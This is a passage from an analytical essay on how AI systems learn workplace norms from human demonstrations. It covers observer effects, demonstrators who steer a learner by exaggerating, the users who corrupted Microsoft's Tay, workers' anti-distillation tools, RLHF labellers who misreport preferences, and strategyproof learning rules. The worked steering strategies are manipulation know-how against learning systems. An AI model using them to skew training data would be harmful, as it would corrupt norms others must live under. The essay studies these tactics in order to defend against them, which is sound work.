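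That group used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy dropped by 2.7 points. The lost accuracy cost them about 14 cents each on average, which they gave up for a stranger's opinion of them in a call of at most two minutes. A learner that ignored the call would infer that they trusted the AI less than they did. Here the correct $m$ for using the AI is negative, so a learner that always adjusted observed behaviour downward would increase the error.

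A warning that a machine will check people's work, with no person behind it, may change their behaviour less than being watched by a person. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with an AI chatbot and warned 12 of them that a detection tool would analyse their work. The warning made no measurable difference to their writing or to how much of it they copied. Judges comparing pairs of texts picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time, slightly above chance. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because it had so few writers and no penalty for anyone the tool caught.

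### Two motives in one number

Adding image concern, $m$, to the learner's model doesn't let it estimate $w$ and $m$ separately if it sees only watched behaviour. The compliance rate depends on $w - c + m$, so even with $c$ given, the learner can infer only the sum $w + m$. The nurse who cleans her hands 80% of the time when watched could have $w = 1$ and $m = 1.39$, $w = 2.39$ and $m = 0$, or $w = 0$ and $m = 2.39$. Unwatched, she would clean her hands 50%, 80% or 27% of the time, respectively.

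More data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose the learner starts with independent estimates of about 1 for $w$ and about 0 for $m$, each with a standard deviation of 1. Enough observed occasions then establish that the sum is 2.39, which is 1.39 more than the initial estimates implied. Because the estimates for the two motives were equally uncertain, the learner splits the excess evenly, giving $w = 1.69$ and $m = 0.69$, each with a standard deviation of 0.71. Further observations would not change these figures. The estimate of $w$ therefore depends partly on the designer's starting assumptions, which determined how much of the excess went to each motive.

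Varying the effort required doesn't distinguish the three nurses either. If the hospital moves the dispensers nearer or further away, their compliance changes in the same way as long as they are watched. The learner needs data on the same people, or similar ones, with a different audience.

### Comparing levels of observation

The simplest comparison is between open and hidden observation, as in Toronto. If the nurse cleans her hands 80% of the time when observed openly and 50% when observed secretly, the learner can solve for $w = 1$ and $m = 1.39$. *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, the 2022 update of American guidance, advises hospitals against using open observation to estimate how often staff clean their hands in routine care.

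Staff sometimes notice hidden observers. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, staff described a nurse who saw the auditors come in, went to the room where everyone was on rounds and warned them to wash their hands. Even students hired to observe went unrecognised for only about a month. Observers in the trial *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* used a cover story and limited each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work had found that compliance tended to rise after about that long. If some staff have noticed the observer, the compliance rate recorded under supposedly hidden observation is too high, so the learner underestimates $m$ and overestimates $w$.

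Sensors can provide a baseline for unwatched behaviour without a hidden observer. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues recorded more than 365,000 uses of hand-hygiene dispensers on two transplant wards while auditors came and went. When an auditor was present, use in the nearest room rose about two and a half times, from 3.98 to 9.86 an hour. The effect was weaker further away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. A learner could therefore take its baseline from the same ward on the same day, if staff had stopped reacting to the sensors. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, a study of Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers, found a statistically significant result with ten observation periods within five weeks, so the comparison may not need much data.

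If staff always know the AI is there, the learner never sees how they behave unobserved and has to extrapolate. Suppose a nurse cleans her hands 80% of the time when fully visible to the AI and 67% when half as visible, perhaps because the camera covers only half the bay. If the effect on the log-odds of compliance is proportional to visibility, she would clean her hands about 50% of the time with no AI. Leonard and Masatu, however, assumed that the first bit of scrutiny has the greatest effect. If the effect grows with the square root of visibility, the same two figures imply only 27%. Two levels of observation can't show which curve is right, and the difference is large enough to change what the hospital thinks its norm is.

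Waiting for people to get used to the AI has a similar weakness. The learner can tell when compliance stops falling, but not whether the effect of being watched has gone. If $m$ falls from 1.39 to 0.5 and stays there, the nurse's compliance levels off at 62%, and a learner that treats this as her unwatched behaviour infers $w = 1.5$. Waiting also has the opposite effect when the observer is hidden, because people start to notice it over time, whereas they stop noticing an open one.

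### Modelling the audience

People already allow for an audience when they judge one another. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2023) call this *virtue discounting*, and found that people see someone as less virtuous when she does a good deed in public than when she does it in private. The two kinds of nurse in the last example show why this makes sense. An observer who sees one of them clean her hands should put her weight at 1.46 if she doesn't know he is there, but at only 1.22 if she does. By the same reasoning, a lapse in public is more revealing than one in private. Someone who skips the hand gel in front of an auditor probably cares very little about it, or is dealing with an emergency.

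A learner could do the same by treating the audience as a motive. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models a television game in which two players each decide in public whether to share a prize or try to take it all. The model attributes to each player wishes about the money and about what other people will conclude from the choice. On a ward, the learner would record who could see each action and estimate a separate $m$ for each kind of audience. It would still need enough variation in the audience to tell the motives apart, and it would have to allow for managers who may choose to visit when the ward is calm.

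To correct for the effect of being watched, a learner may need to record how the people present behave as well as who they are. The Toronto students noted whether a senior physician was with the trainees they observed. Trainees cleaned their hands 55.5% of the time when one was there and 56.8% when none was, so a learner that adjusted only for the senior physician's presence would have found almost no effect. But trainees cleaned their hands 79.5% of the time when the senior physician did and 18.9% when the senior physician didn't. Some of this difference may come from the situation, since both have more reason to clean their hands before seeing a patient in isolation. Still, it suggests that trainees infer what the senior physician expects from what he or she does, and that a senior physician who skips hand cleaning can make a rule look weaker than it would if nobody were watching.

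Even unwatched behaviour reflects motives other than commitment to the rule. The hidden students saw staff clean their hands on 75% of occasions with patients in isolation and 47% with other patients, and more often after touching a patient than before. Kovacs-Litman and colleagues interpret this as self-protection. The weight $w$ that a learner recovers from unwatched behaviour therefore includes both a nurse's fear of infection and her commitment to the rule. To separate the two, the learner would have to compare occasions when clean hands protect her with occasions when they protect only the patient.

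## How do self-interested demonstrators steer what is learned?

Nurses mostly agree that clean hands are good, but they may disagree about other norms an AI could learn from them, such as how long a break should last. When they disagree, each has a reason to influence what the AI learns.

*Steering* is acting so that the learner adopts a rule that serves the demonstrator. It differs from teaching, where the demonstrator wants the learner to get the norm right, and from trying to look good, where she cares what her audience thinks of her, whatever rule the learner adopts.

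These motives can produce the same behaviour on camera, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If the hospital announces that the AI has stopped learning but managers will still watch the recordings, a nurse who wants to look good will carry on as before, while a nurse who was teaching or steering the AI no longer has a reason to do so. If the AI is still learning but has already learned the ward's norm correctly, a nurse who was teaching it can stop, but one who dislikes the norm will keep trying to shift it.

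### Five nurses and the length of a break

An AI that plans shifts must learn how long staff breaks may last. Five nurses think the limit should be 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes, respectively. The AI adopts the average length of the breaks it observes. This would be the most probable limit if the nurses all had the same limit in mind and missed it by random, normally distributed amounts. If each nurse takes the break she thinks is right, the AI sets the limit at 40 minutes.

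The nurse who wants 60 can raise the average by staying out longer, but she doesn't actually want a longer break than that. She has patients waiting, and her colleagues will notice. If she takes a break of $x$ minutes and the AI adopts a limit of $r$, suppose she tries to make this total as small as possible:

$$(r - 60)^2 + k\,(x - 60)^2, \qquad r = \frac{140 + x}{5}$$

The first term is the squared distance of the rule from her ideal, and the second is the squared distance of her own break from it. Here $k$ is how much she minds taking the wrong break, compared with how much she minds the wrong rule. If the other four act on their ideals, her best choice is

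$$x = 60 + \frac{100}{1 + 25k}$$

| $k$ | Her break (minutes) | Limit the AI adopts (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.1 | 88.6 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

If long breaks have no downside for her, she stays out for 160 minutes and gets exactly the limit she wants. With $k = 1$ she barely exaggerates, so the rule barely changes. She is equally self-interested in every row, so the downside of a long break limits how far she shifts the rule the AI learns.

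A larger group also protects the AI, though much better from individuals than from an organised group. If a nurse's ideal is $g$ minutes from the average of $n$ nurses' ideals, she can move the rule by $g/(1 + kn^2)$ minutes. On a ward of 50, with ten nurses at each ideal, one nurse who wants 60 minutes and has $k = 0.1$ would take a 64-minute break and raise the limit by about five seconds. If all ten who want 60 minutes steered independently, they would raise it by 0.8 minutes. But if they agreed beforehand to take 88.6 minutes each, the limit would rise to 45.7 minutes, the same as when one nurse steered in a group of five.

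### When everyone steers

The other four nurses can steer too. Suppose all five have $k = 0.1$ and each chooses the break that is best for her, given what the others do. Since nobody can take a break shorter than zero, they end up taking breaks of about 0, 7, 37, 67 and 97 minutes, and the AI sets the limit at 41.5 minutes.

Their exaggerations nearly cancel out. They would cancel exactly, at 40 minutes, if the nurse who wants 20 could take a break of minus 20 minutes. But she can't go below zero, while the nurse who wants 60 can keep taking longer breaks. When a scale has a limit at only one end, people who want to push the rule away from that end have an advantage.

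By their own scoring, all five nurses are worse off than if nobody had steered, but none of them would gain by being the only one to stop. For example, if the nurse who wants 60 minutes went back to taking 60, the limit would drop to 34.2 minutes.

The AI would also greatly overestimate how much the nurses disagree. The limit it infers is nearly right, but their breaks range from 0 to 97 minutes, while their ideals range only from 20 to 60. A learner that used the spread of breaks to judge whether the ward had a shared norm might conclude that it didn't.

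### Listeners who shape their recommendations

The best experimental evidence that people adapt to a learner in this way comes from music. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user chooses her responses to maximise her total enjoyment over all $T$ recommendations:

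$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is the item the service recommends at step $t$, $B_t$ is what she does with it, and $U$ is how much she enjoys the result. She might skip a cat video she would have liked because she expects watching it would fill her feed with cat videos. Like the nurse with her long break, she accepts a worse outcome now to influence what the algorithm does later.

To test whether real people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute sessions. They told half that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened,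 and the rest nothing new. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in behaviour couldn't be due to the algorithm's choices.

People rated an average of 11.7 songs if they thought likes and dislikes counted most, and 6.4 if they thought listening time did. The group given no new information fell in between, which suggests that people already assume music services use their likes.

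Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour. Participants who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and clicked the player's other controls about seven more times. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain all of this, because they never told participants they were counting those other clicks.

Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that knowing what the algorithm counts had more effect on participants who expected recommendations, as it should if people adapt to get better ones. Participants who weren't expecting recommendations still rated more songs when they thought ratings counted. They may have carried over a habit from services such as Spotify, or they may have wanted to help the study, which would be closer to teaching than to steering.

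Even the participants who expected recommendations had little reason to mislead the algorithm, because it was meant to find songs they liked, and they wanted that too. The experiment therefore shows that people adapt their behaviour to what they believe a learner counts, but it doesn't show that they would misrepresent a norm that other people have to live under.

The survey afterwards comes closer to that. Nearly half the participants said they definitely adapted their behaviour to the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. These users send false signals about what they enjoy now because truthful ones would get them a worse feed. Cen and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Haupt and others in which users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes, much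 as the five nurses exaggerate their distance from the average.

This is a problem for any AI that learns norms from people who think they know how it works. Suppose the hospital says the AI will count only breaks that nurses log in an app. A nurse who wants a higher limit on break length may then log her long breaks and leave out her short ones, without changing how long she spends away from the ward. Changing what the AI counts changes the data it gets, so a record collected under one learning rule may be a poor guide to what people would do under another.

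### When steering costs almost nothing

The users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay steered it with a very small $k$. Microsoft unveiled Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016, and by Friday its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for the chatbot's offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Sending an offensive message to the chatbot Tay took a few seconds, whereas a nurse who takes a 160-minute break loses much of her working day. Tay's users also didn't have to live under any rule it learned. They sent the messages even though they presumably got only amusement from doing so.

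The episode shows that a designer can't assume people will steer a learner only when they have something serious to gain. It wasn't an experiment, though, so we can't tell from it how much influence each user had or how a more cautious learner would have fared.

### Photographers who stopped contributing

People who dislike what an AI will do with their data may withhold it rather than distort it. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, measured this on Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures that are mostly free to use. In August 2020, Unsplash released a set of 25,000 nature pictures for commercial use, including training AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out.

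Unsplash released only some of the pictures that met its criteria, and they were drawn from its database in a largely arbitrary order. Peukert and colleagues could therefore compare 8,298 photographers whose pictures were released with 3,754 who had suitable pictures but none released. Photographers in the first group had each been uploading about 2.9 pictures a month. After the release, their uploads fell by about 1.1 pictures a month relative to the second group, or nearly 40%.

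The drop was 22% for photographers with one picture in the set and 45% for those with several. It also grew from 34% to 49% after August 2022, when AI image generators became widely known. Photographers who also used Instagram did not post detectably less there, so they don't seem to have given up photography.

A weakness of the comparison is that photographers with pictures in the set were already uploading more than twice as many as the others before the release. If everyone had lost interest in Unsplash and cut their uploads by the same percentage, the busier group's uploads would still have fallen by a larger number. But uploads in the two groups had moved in parallel for the previous 18 months, and Peukert and colleagues report broadly similar results from a model of proportional changes.

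Photographers with more to lose cut their uploads more. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire uploaded about 1.6 fewer pictures a month, compared with 0.7 fewer for those who didn't. Photographers who owned professional equipment also cut back more than those who didn't, but the difference was smaller.

New pictures from the affected group became about 5% more similar, on average, to those already on the site. Individual photographers hardly changed what they uploaded, and most of the shift came from a change in who was still contributing. A learner that checked each photographer's record for signs of distortion would therefore have found very little.

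This case involves photographs rather than norms, and the photographers may not have been trying to influence what an AI learned. In the online comments that Peukert and colleagues collected, many complained that Unsplash was devaluing their work. But an AI can draw the wrong conclusions when some of its demonstrators leave, whatever their reasons.

### Workers who train their replacements

Workers who think an AI will replace them have an unusually strong reason to spoil its training data. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) describes how companies record employees' messages and mouse and keyboard movements, train a model on these records, and then move the employees into overseeing the model.

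Some workers in China have responded with software that helps them withhold their expertise. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) reports that colleague.skill, a tool for making AI copies of colleagues, went viral, and that someone released anti-distillation.skill within a week. Employees can use anti-distillation.skill to rewrite documents about their jobs, replacing their real insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeping the originals. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers hand over standard procedures while holding back skills that are hard to replace, such as critical judgment.

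Documents like these would be hard for a learner to reject, because everything in them is true. If a nurse handed over the ward's hand-hygiene checklist but kept her judgment about emergencies to herself, the AI would learn a norm without its exceptions. An honest nurse can leave out the same exceptions to make the norm look clear, so the AI couldn't tell from the omission whether its teacher was honest or self-interested.

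It isn't clear how many people have used these tools. Caixin Global reports that anti-distillation.skill attracted more than four million views, but views don't measure use. The tool alters written descriptions of work, and someone who submits a useless document may still do her job normally on camera.

Reports from other countries give clearer evidence that workers oppose being recorded than that they spoil the data. *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) describes resistance in India, where factory workers have had to wear head cameras. Workers can resist by refusing the camera, complaining about it or sewing badly in front of it, but only bad sewing would teach a robot the wrong movements. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the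 company collecting their computer-use data for AI training, but a petition doesn't distort the data either.

Futurism's *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job* reports that 29% of the office workers surveyed admitted to sabotaging their company's AI efforts, but the survey counted entering company information into public chatbots, using unapproved AI tools and passing on poor AI output without fixing it as sabotage. None of these involves demonstrating a job badly, and an employee might do any of them out of convenience. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI to businesses.

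Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, mentions workers who admitted tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. This is closer to steering, but it affects what an employer believes about the AI, not necessarily what the AI learns.

The evidence that workers deliberately degrade demonstrations of their jobs is therefore thin. These reports establish a motive and, in China, a means, but they don't measure how much spoiled material reached an AI or what effect it had. Workers who do this successfully have good reason to hide it, so we can't conclude that it is rare.

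### Whose norm the AI learns

An AI that averages what it sees tends to move towards what the people who care most about the rule want. Suppose the nurse who wants 60 minutes comes to care twice as much about the limit on breaks. She then acts as if $k$ had halved from 0.1 to 0.05. If she is the only one steering, she takes a break of 104 minutes and the limit rises to 48.9 minutes.

Cen and colleagues found some support for this pattern. Expecting recommendations raised the number of ratings by 4.7 among frequent users of music services, who presumably gain more from good recommendations, and by 1.5 among infrequent users. An AI that infers that this nurse wants 104 minutes has misunderstood her, even if people who care more about a rule should perhaps have more say in it.

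People who supply more data also get more influence, even when they are honest. If the nurse who wants 60 minutes works twice as many shifts as the others, and the AI averages over breaks instead of people, the limit rises from 40 to 43.3 minutes without any steering. If she also steers with $k = 0.1$, and minds each overlong break as much as before, the limit rises to 49.3 minutes.

Nurses who care about their image could be more reluctant to steer towards a lenient rule than a strict one, because taking very long breaks looks lazy and skipping a break looks dedicated. Suppose $k$ is 1 for the nurse who wants 60 minutes and 0.1 for the nurse who wants 20, and the other three don't steer. The strict nurse takes no break, the lenient one takes 64.6 minutes, and the limit falls to 36.9. The AI learns a stricter norm than the average nurse wants, partly because skipping a break looks better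 on camera than taking a long one.

Withdrawal can bias the norm in the opposite direction from steering. If the two nurses who want the longest breaks opt out because they dislike the AI, the average of the remaining three is 30 minutes. Opting out makes the rule worse for the two who left, and they will still have to follow it if it applies to the whole ward.

A hospital can count the nurses who opt out, but not those who steer. It could ask the nurses who opt out what limit they would prefer and include their answers in the average. However, saying "160 minutes" takes much less effort than staying away from the ward that long, so they might exaggerate their answers even more than they would have exaggerated their breaks.

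## Which learning rules remove the reason to steer?

The AI averages everyone's breaks to set the limit, so a nurse who wants longer breaks can raise it by exaggerating. Each extra minute she stays away raises the average. The AI could instead use the median, the middle value when the breaks are sorted by length.

### Replacing the average with the median

If the five nurses take the breaks they think are right (20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes), the median is 40 minutes, the same as the average. If the nurse who wants 60 takes 160 instead, the median is still 40. She can change the limit only by taking less than 40 minutes, which moves it further from the 60 she wants. A 25-minute break, for example, would lower the limit to 30.

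The other four can't gain either. A nurse who wants more or less than the median can move it only further from the limit she wants, and the nurse in the middle already has the limit she wants. This makes the median rule *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody gains by misrepresenting what they want. The AI also gets a more accurate picture of how much the nurses disagree, because it sees breaks of 20 to 60 minutes instead of 0 to 97.

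Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe strategyproof rules as menus. Other people's choices determine which outcomes a person can bring about, and if she is honest, the rule gives her the one she likes best. Suppose the rule sets the limit at the median break, and the other four nurses take 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes. The fifth can then bring about any limit from 30 to 40 minutes. If she wants 60 minutes and takes a 60-minute break, the limit is 40, the closest she can get. Under averaging, she could bring about any limit from 28 minutes up, including 60, but the same honest break would produce a limit of only 40.

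This works only if the AI counts each nurse once. If it instead takes the median of all recorded breaks, and the nurse who wants 60 minutes works three times as many shifts as the others, the limit rises to 50 minutes.

### Where the median stops working

The argument assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each nurse has one ideal limit and moving further from it in either direction is worse for her. Suppose the nurse who wants 60 minutes uses her break to go home for lunch. If she can't have an hour, she would rather have 30 minutes than 40, because 40 is too short for the trip and a 30-minute break lets her finish work earlier. An honest break gives her a limit of 40, but taking 20 minutes lowers the limit to 30, which she prefers.

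The argument also assumes that the AI is learning a single number. Suppose it learns both how many breaks a shift should include and how long each should be, and takes the median of each. One nurse wants an hour's rest in total, ideally as two 30-minute breaks. Her four colleagues take one, two, three and three breaks, all of 20 minutes, so the median length will be 20 minutes whatever she does. If she takes two breaks, the median number is two and she gets 40 minutes' rest. If she takes three, the median is three and she gets her hour. Taking separate medians removes the reason to steer only if what each person wants on one question doesn't depend on the answer to the other.

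Some norms don't involve a scale. For example, three nurses might hand over to the next shift differently, the first at the bedside, the second in the office and the third by phone. The AI copies the most common practice and picks at random if there is a tie. The first nurse values bedside handover at 0.55, office handover at 0.40 and phone handover at 0.05. If she stays at the bedside, the three practices tie, and the random pick is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she switches to office handover, it wins and she gets 0.40.

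The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a cleverer rule can't fully solve this problem. If people may rank the options in any order, every rule that chooses an option without using chance has at least one of three drawbacks: one person always decides, only two options can ever win, or somebody can sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want. The median rule avoids these drawbacks because it applies only to single-peaked preferences, which exclude many of the possible rankings.

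Gibbard later showed that adding randomness helps only a little. The AI could copy a nurse picked at random, and then nobody would have a reason to lie. But the AI would be as likely to set the break limit at 20 minutes as at 40.

### When honest work is the best strategy

A demonstration requires people to act on the preference they show, whereas a vote matters to the voter only through its effect on the election result. A nurse who pretends to prefer office handover, for example, must actually hand over in the office.

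Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, use this difference to get around Gibbard's result. They extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which one person and one robot share a payoff, to several people who want different things. Each person first does some work while the AI watches. The AI infers what they value and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Person $i$ chooses her demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

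$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N)\big)$$

Here $R_i$ is her reward function, $g$ is the AI's rule for turning all $N$ demonstrations into behaviour, and $\beta$ is how much her own work matters to her compared with what the AI does afterwards.

When $\beta$ is zero, steering is easy. One standard form of IRL chooses a reward function that makes the AI's behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. To manipulate it, a person aims for $N$ times what she wants, minus the total of what everyone else did. The nurse who wants 60 minutes would take a break of 5 × 60 − 140 = 160 minutes, the same as before. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best manipulative demonstration for more complicated tasks too, so a designer can't rely on manipulation being hard to work out.

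A large enough $\beta$ makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice, payoffs lie between 0 and $M$, and a person's favourite option is worth at least $\gamma$ more to her than any other. By demonstrating something else, she loses at least $\beta\gamma$ at work and gains at most $M$ from the AI. If $\beta > M/\gamma$, she does best to work honestly, whatever the others do and whatever learning rule the AI uses. (The paper states the same threshold for tasks with many steps, but its $M$ limits the reward for one step. Over a whole task a lie could gain more than that, so the threshold would have to be higher.)

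For the nurse who prefers bedside handover, the guarantee requires $\beta$ to be above 0.55/0.15, or about 3.7. This threshold is high because the guarantee has to hold for every possible learning rule. If the AI copies the most common practice, $\beta = 1$ is enough. Honest work is then worth 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88 to her, while switching to the office is worth 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80.

Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, with three voters and three options, a third of all possible preferences could give a voter a reason to lie when only the AI's choice mattered. With $\beta = 1$, the share was a ninth.

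Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to people who care only about the outcome the rule selects. Here each person also bears the consequences of their own demonstration, which gives them a reason to demonstrate honestly whatever the AI does.

Break lengths don't meet the condition, because a nurse can always exaggerate by one more minute and lose almost nothing. That is why the nurse with $k = 1$ still took a 63.8-minute break under averaging. If breaks came only in steps of ten minutes, she would take 60, because under the last section's scoring a 70-minute break would lose her 100 points at work and gain her only 76 from the higher limit.

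A hospital can raise $\beta$ by learning from more ordinary work. In an earlier paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that people give more weight to their own work when they provide more demonstrations, and less when the AI will act more often afterwards. The second effect is a problem for norms, because a nurse may care far more about a rule the AI will apply for years than about a few weeks of awkward breaks.

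Fickinger and colleagues also suggest that Microsoft's chatbot Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter users. This is plausible, since sending an offensive message from a work account could get someone fired, but nobody has tested it.

Even if people act honestly, the AI may not learn the best rule. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so that she works down her list and reveals her full ranking. In the worst case, the total value still falls short of the best possible by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

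### The price of ruling out lies

Many AI systems learn from what people report instead of from how those people work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people called labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the system infers a reward function from their answers. A false answer takes no more effort than a true one, so $\beta$ is close to zero.

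*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how one labeller can exploit this. In a concrete version of its example, one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both labellers are honest, the system chooses A, whose total value is 1 against B's 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, A appears to be worth nothing to her. A's total drops to 0.5, so the system chooses B. Her payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to 0.

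A single liar can do much more damage than this, however many labellers there are. In another of the paper's examples, one labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including her. The system then picks an option that has this feature but is worth very little to her and nothing to anyone else.

Ruling out all such lies can lose just as much value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value, where $k$ is the number of labellers, not the nurse's dislike of long breaks. Suppose five people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice has a total value of 4.95. A rule that lets one person decide, even one picked at random, gets only about 1. A rule limited to two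 options does no better if neither is the shared choice.

Their alternative gives up a little strategyproofness and assumes more about the problem. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each labeller values each feature of the output, along with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across labellers for each feature separately.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

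The main assumption is that the AI can adjust every feature independently. It then has to learn only whether the median labeller likes or dislikes each feature, and a labeller can't change that in their favour by exaggerating. The assumption fails in the example with two answers, where the more accurate answer was less friendly.

Some reason to lie remains because the system has to estimate people's preferences from a limited number of comparisons. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of that number, so it halves if she makes four times as many comparisons. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep the same guaranteed limit on estimation error. These results are theorems, and Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on people.

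Wojtowicz and colleagues set the estimation problem aside and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people reported their preferences directly. One such rule holds a separate vote on each choice between two actions that the AI will face. Only the direction of each person's preference counts, so people gain nothing by exaggerating, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit doesn't apply with only two options at a time. As with separate medians, the rule is strategyproof only if the result of one vote doesn't change what people want in another. Their model ensures this by adding up the value of each choice.

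*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) takes another approach, which aims to give crowd workers more long-term influence or pay if their feedback is truthful. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that adjusted labellers' weights to find the most accurate one. This makes sense when there is a right answer, but five nurses who want different limits can all be telling the truth, so the AI can't use accuracy to find the honest ones.

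### Responding less to data that people can manipulate

An AI that can't remove people's reason to steer it may still be able to weaken that reason. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker who uses data that people can manipulate should commit in advance to respond less to the data than will seem best once the data arrive.

Suppose an AI sets a separate break limit for each of many wards. It wants each limit to match $\eta$, the length of break that staff would naturally take there, measured from the hospital average. For every extra minute in a ward's record, the AI adds $\beta$ minutes to the limit. (This $\beta$ is Frankel and Kartik's, and has nothing to do with the one above.) Staff want higher limits, so the AI records

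$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is how readily a ward exaggerates. The AI can subtract the average exaggeration, but not the differences between wards. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error in the limits is $(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$. The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences, and the second is the error from responding to exaggeration.

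| Response to each recorded minute, $\beta$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the record) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (no wish to change afterwards) | 0.32 |
| 1 (take the record at face value) | 1.00 |

An AI that takes the record at face value does as badly here as one that ignores it. If it keeps adjusting its response, $\beta$, to fit the latest data, $\beta$ can settle at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. Lowering $\beta$ slightly from there introduces only a tiny error in how the AI uses the record, but it reduces exaggeration enough to make the record noticeably more informative.

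Keeping to 0.59 is difficult because, once staff have adapted to it and exaggerate less, the data suggest a response of 0.74. If staff expect the AI to switch to 0.74, they will exaggerate more from the start. A hospital would therefore need to fix the rule in advance and convince staff that it won't change.

The advice can reverse if the AI ought to take $\gamma$ into account. A ward may push harder for long breaks because its staff need them more. In this example, if the AI's target gives more than about 38% of the weight to $\gamma$ and the rest to $\eta$, the AI should respond more strongly than the data will later suggest. The advice may also reverse if the hospital wants the behaviour itself. An AI that rewards clean hands might respond strongly to the record because even exaggerated hand-cleaning protects patients.

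### Minorities, alliances and misunderstandings

The median ignores how far people are from the middle, which stops them from exaggerating but also from showing a genuine need. If three nurses want 40-minute breaks and two need 60 because of a medical condition, the median is 40 and the average is 48. If those two need 90 minutes instead, the average rises to 60 but the median stays at 40.

Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best policy as the group grows. Their proof treats the median and the average of a large group as nearly equal, which needn't be true when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 60% of people slightly like a feature, valuing it at 1, and 40% strongly dislike it, valuing it at −3. The median is positive, so the AI adopts the feature however many labellers there are, even though its average value is −0.6.

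Averaging doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that the averaging in RLHF can smooth away rare but important preferences. If the AI copied a nurse picked at random, the two with a medical condition would have a 40% chance of getting the limit they need and a 60% chance of getting no help. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that limit how much harm the AI may do to any person or group. These could serve the two nurses better than the median or the average, but people might then exaggerate the harm they would suffer. A hospital could instead set the general limit by the median and grant medical exceptions on other evidence.

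These definitions of strategyproofness cover only one person acting alone, but for a single break limit, the median can also resist groups. On the ward of 50 in the last section, the ten nurses who wanted 60 minutes could together raise an average by nearly six minutes, but they couldn't raise the median. To do that, they would have to win over nurses who want 40 minutes or less, perhaps by offering to swap shifts.

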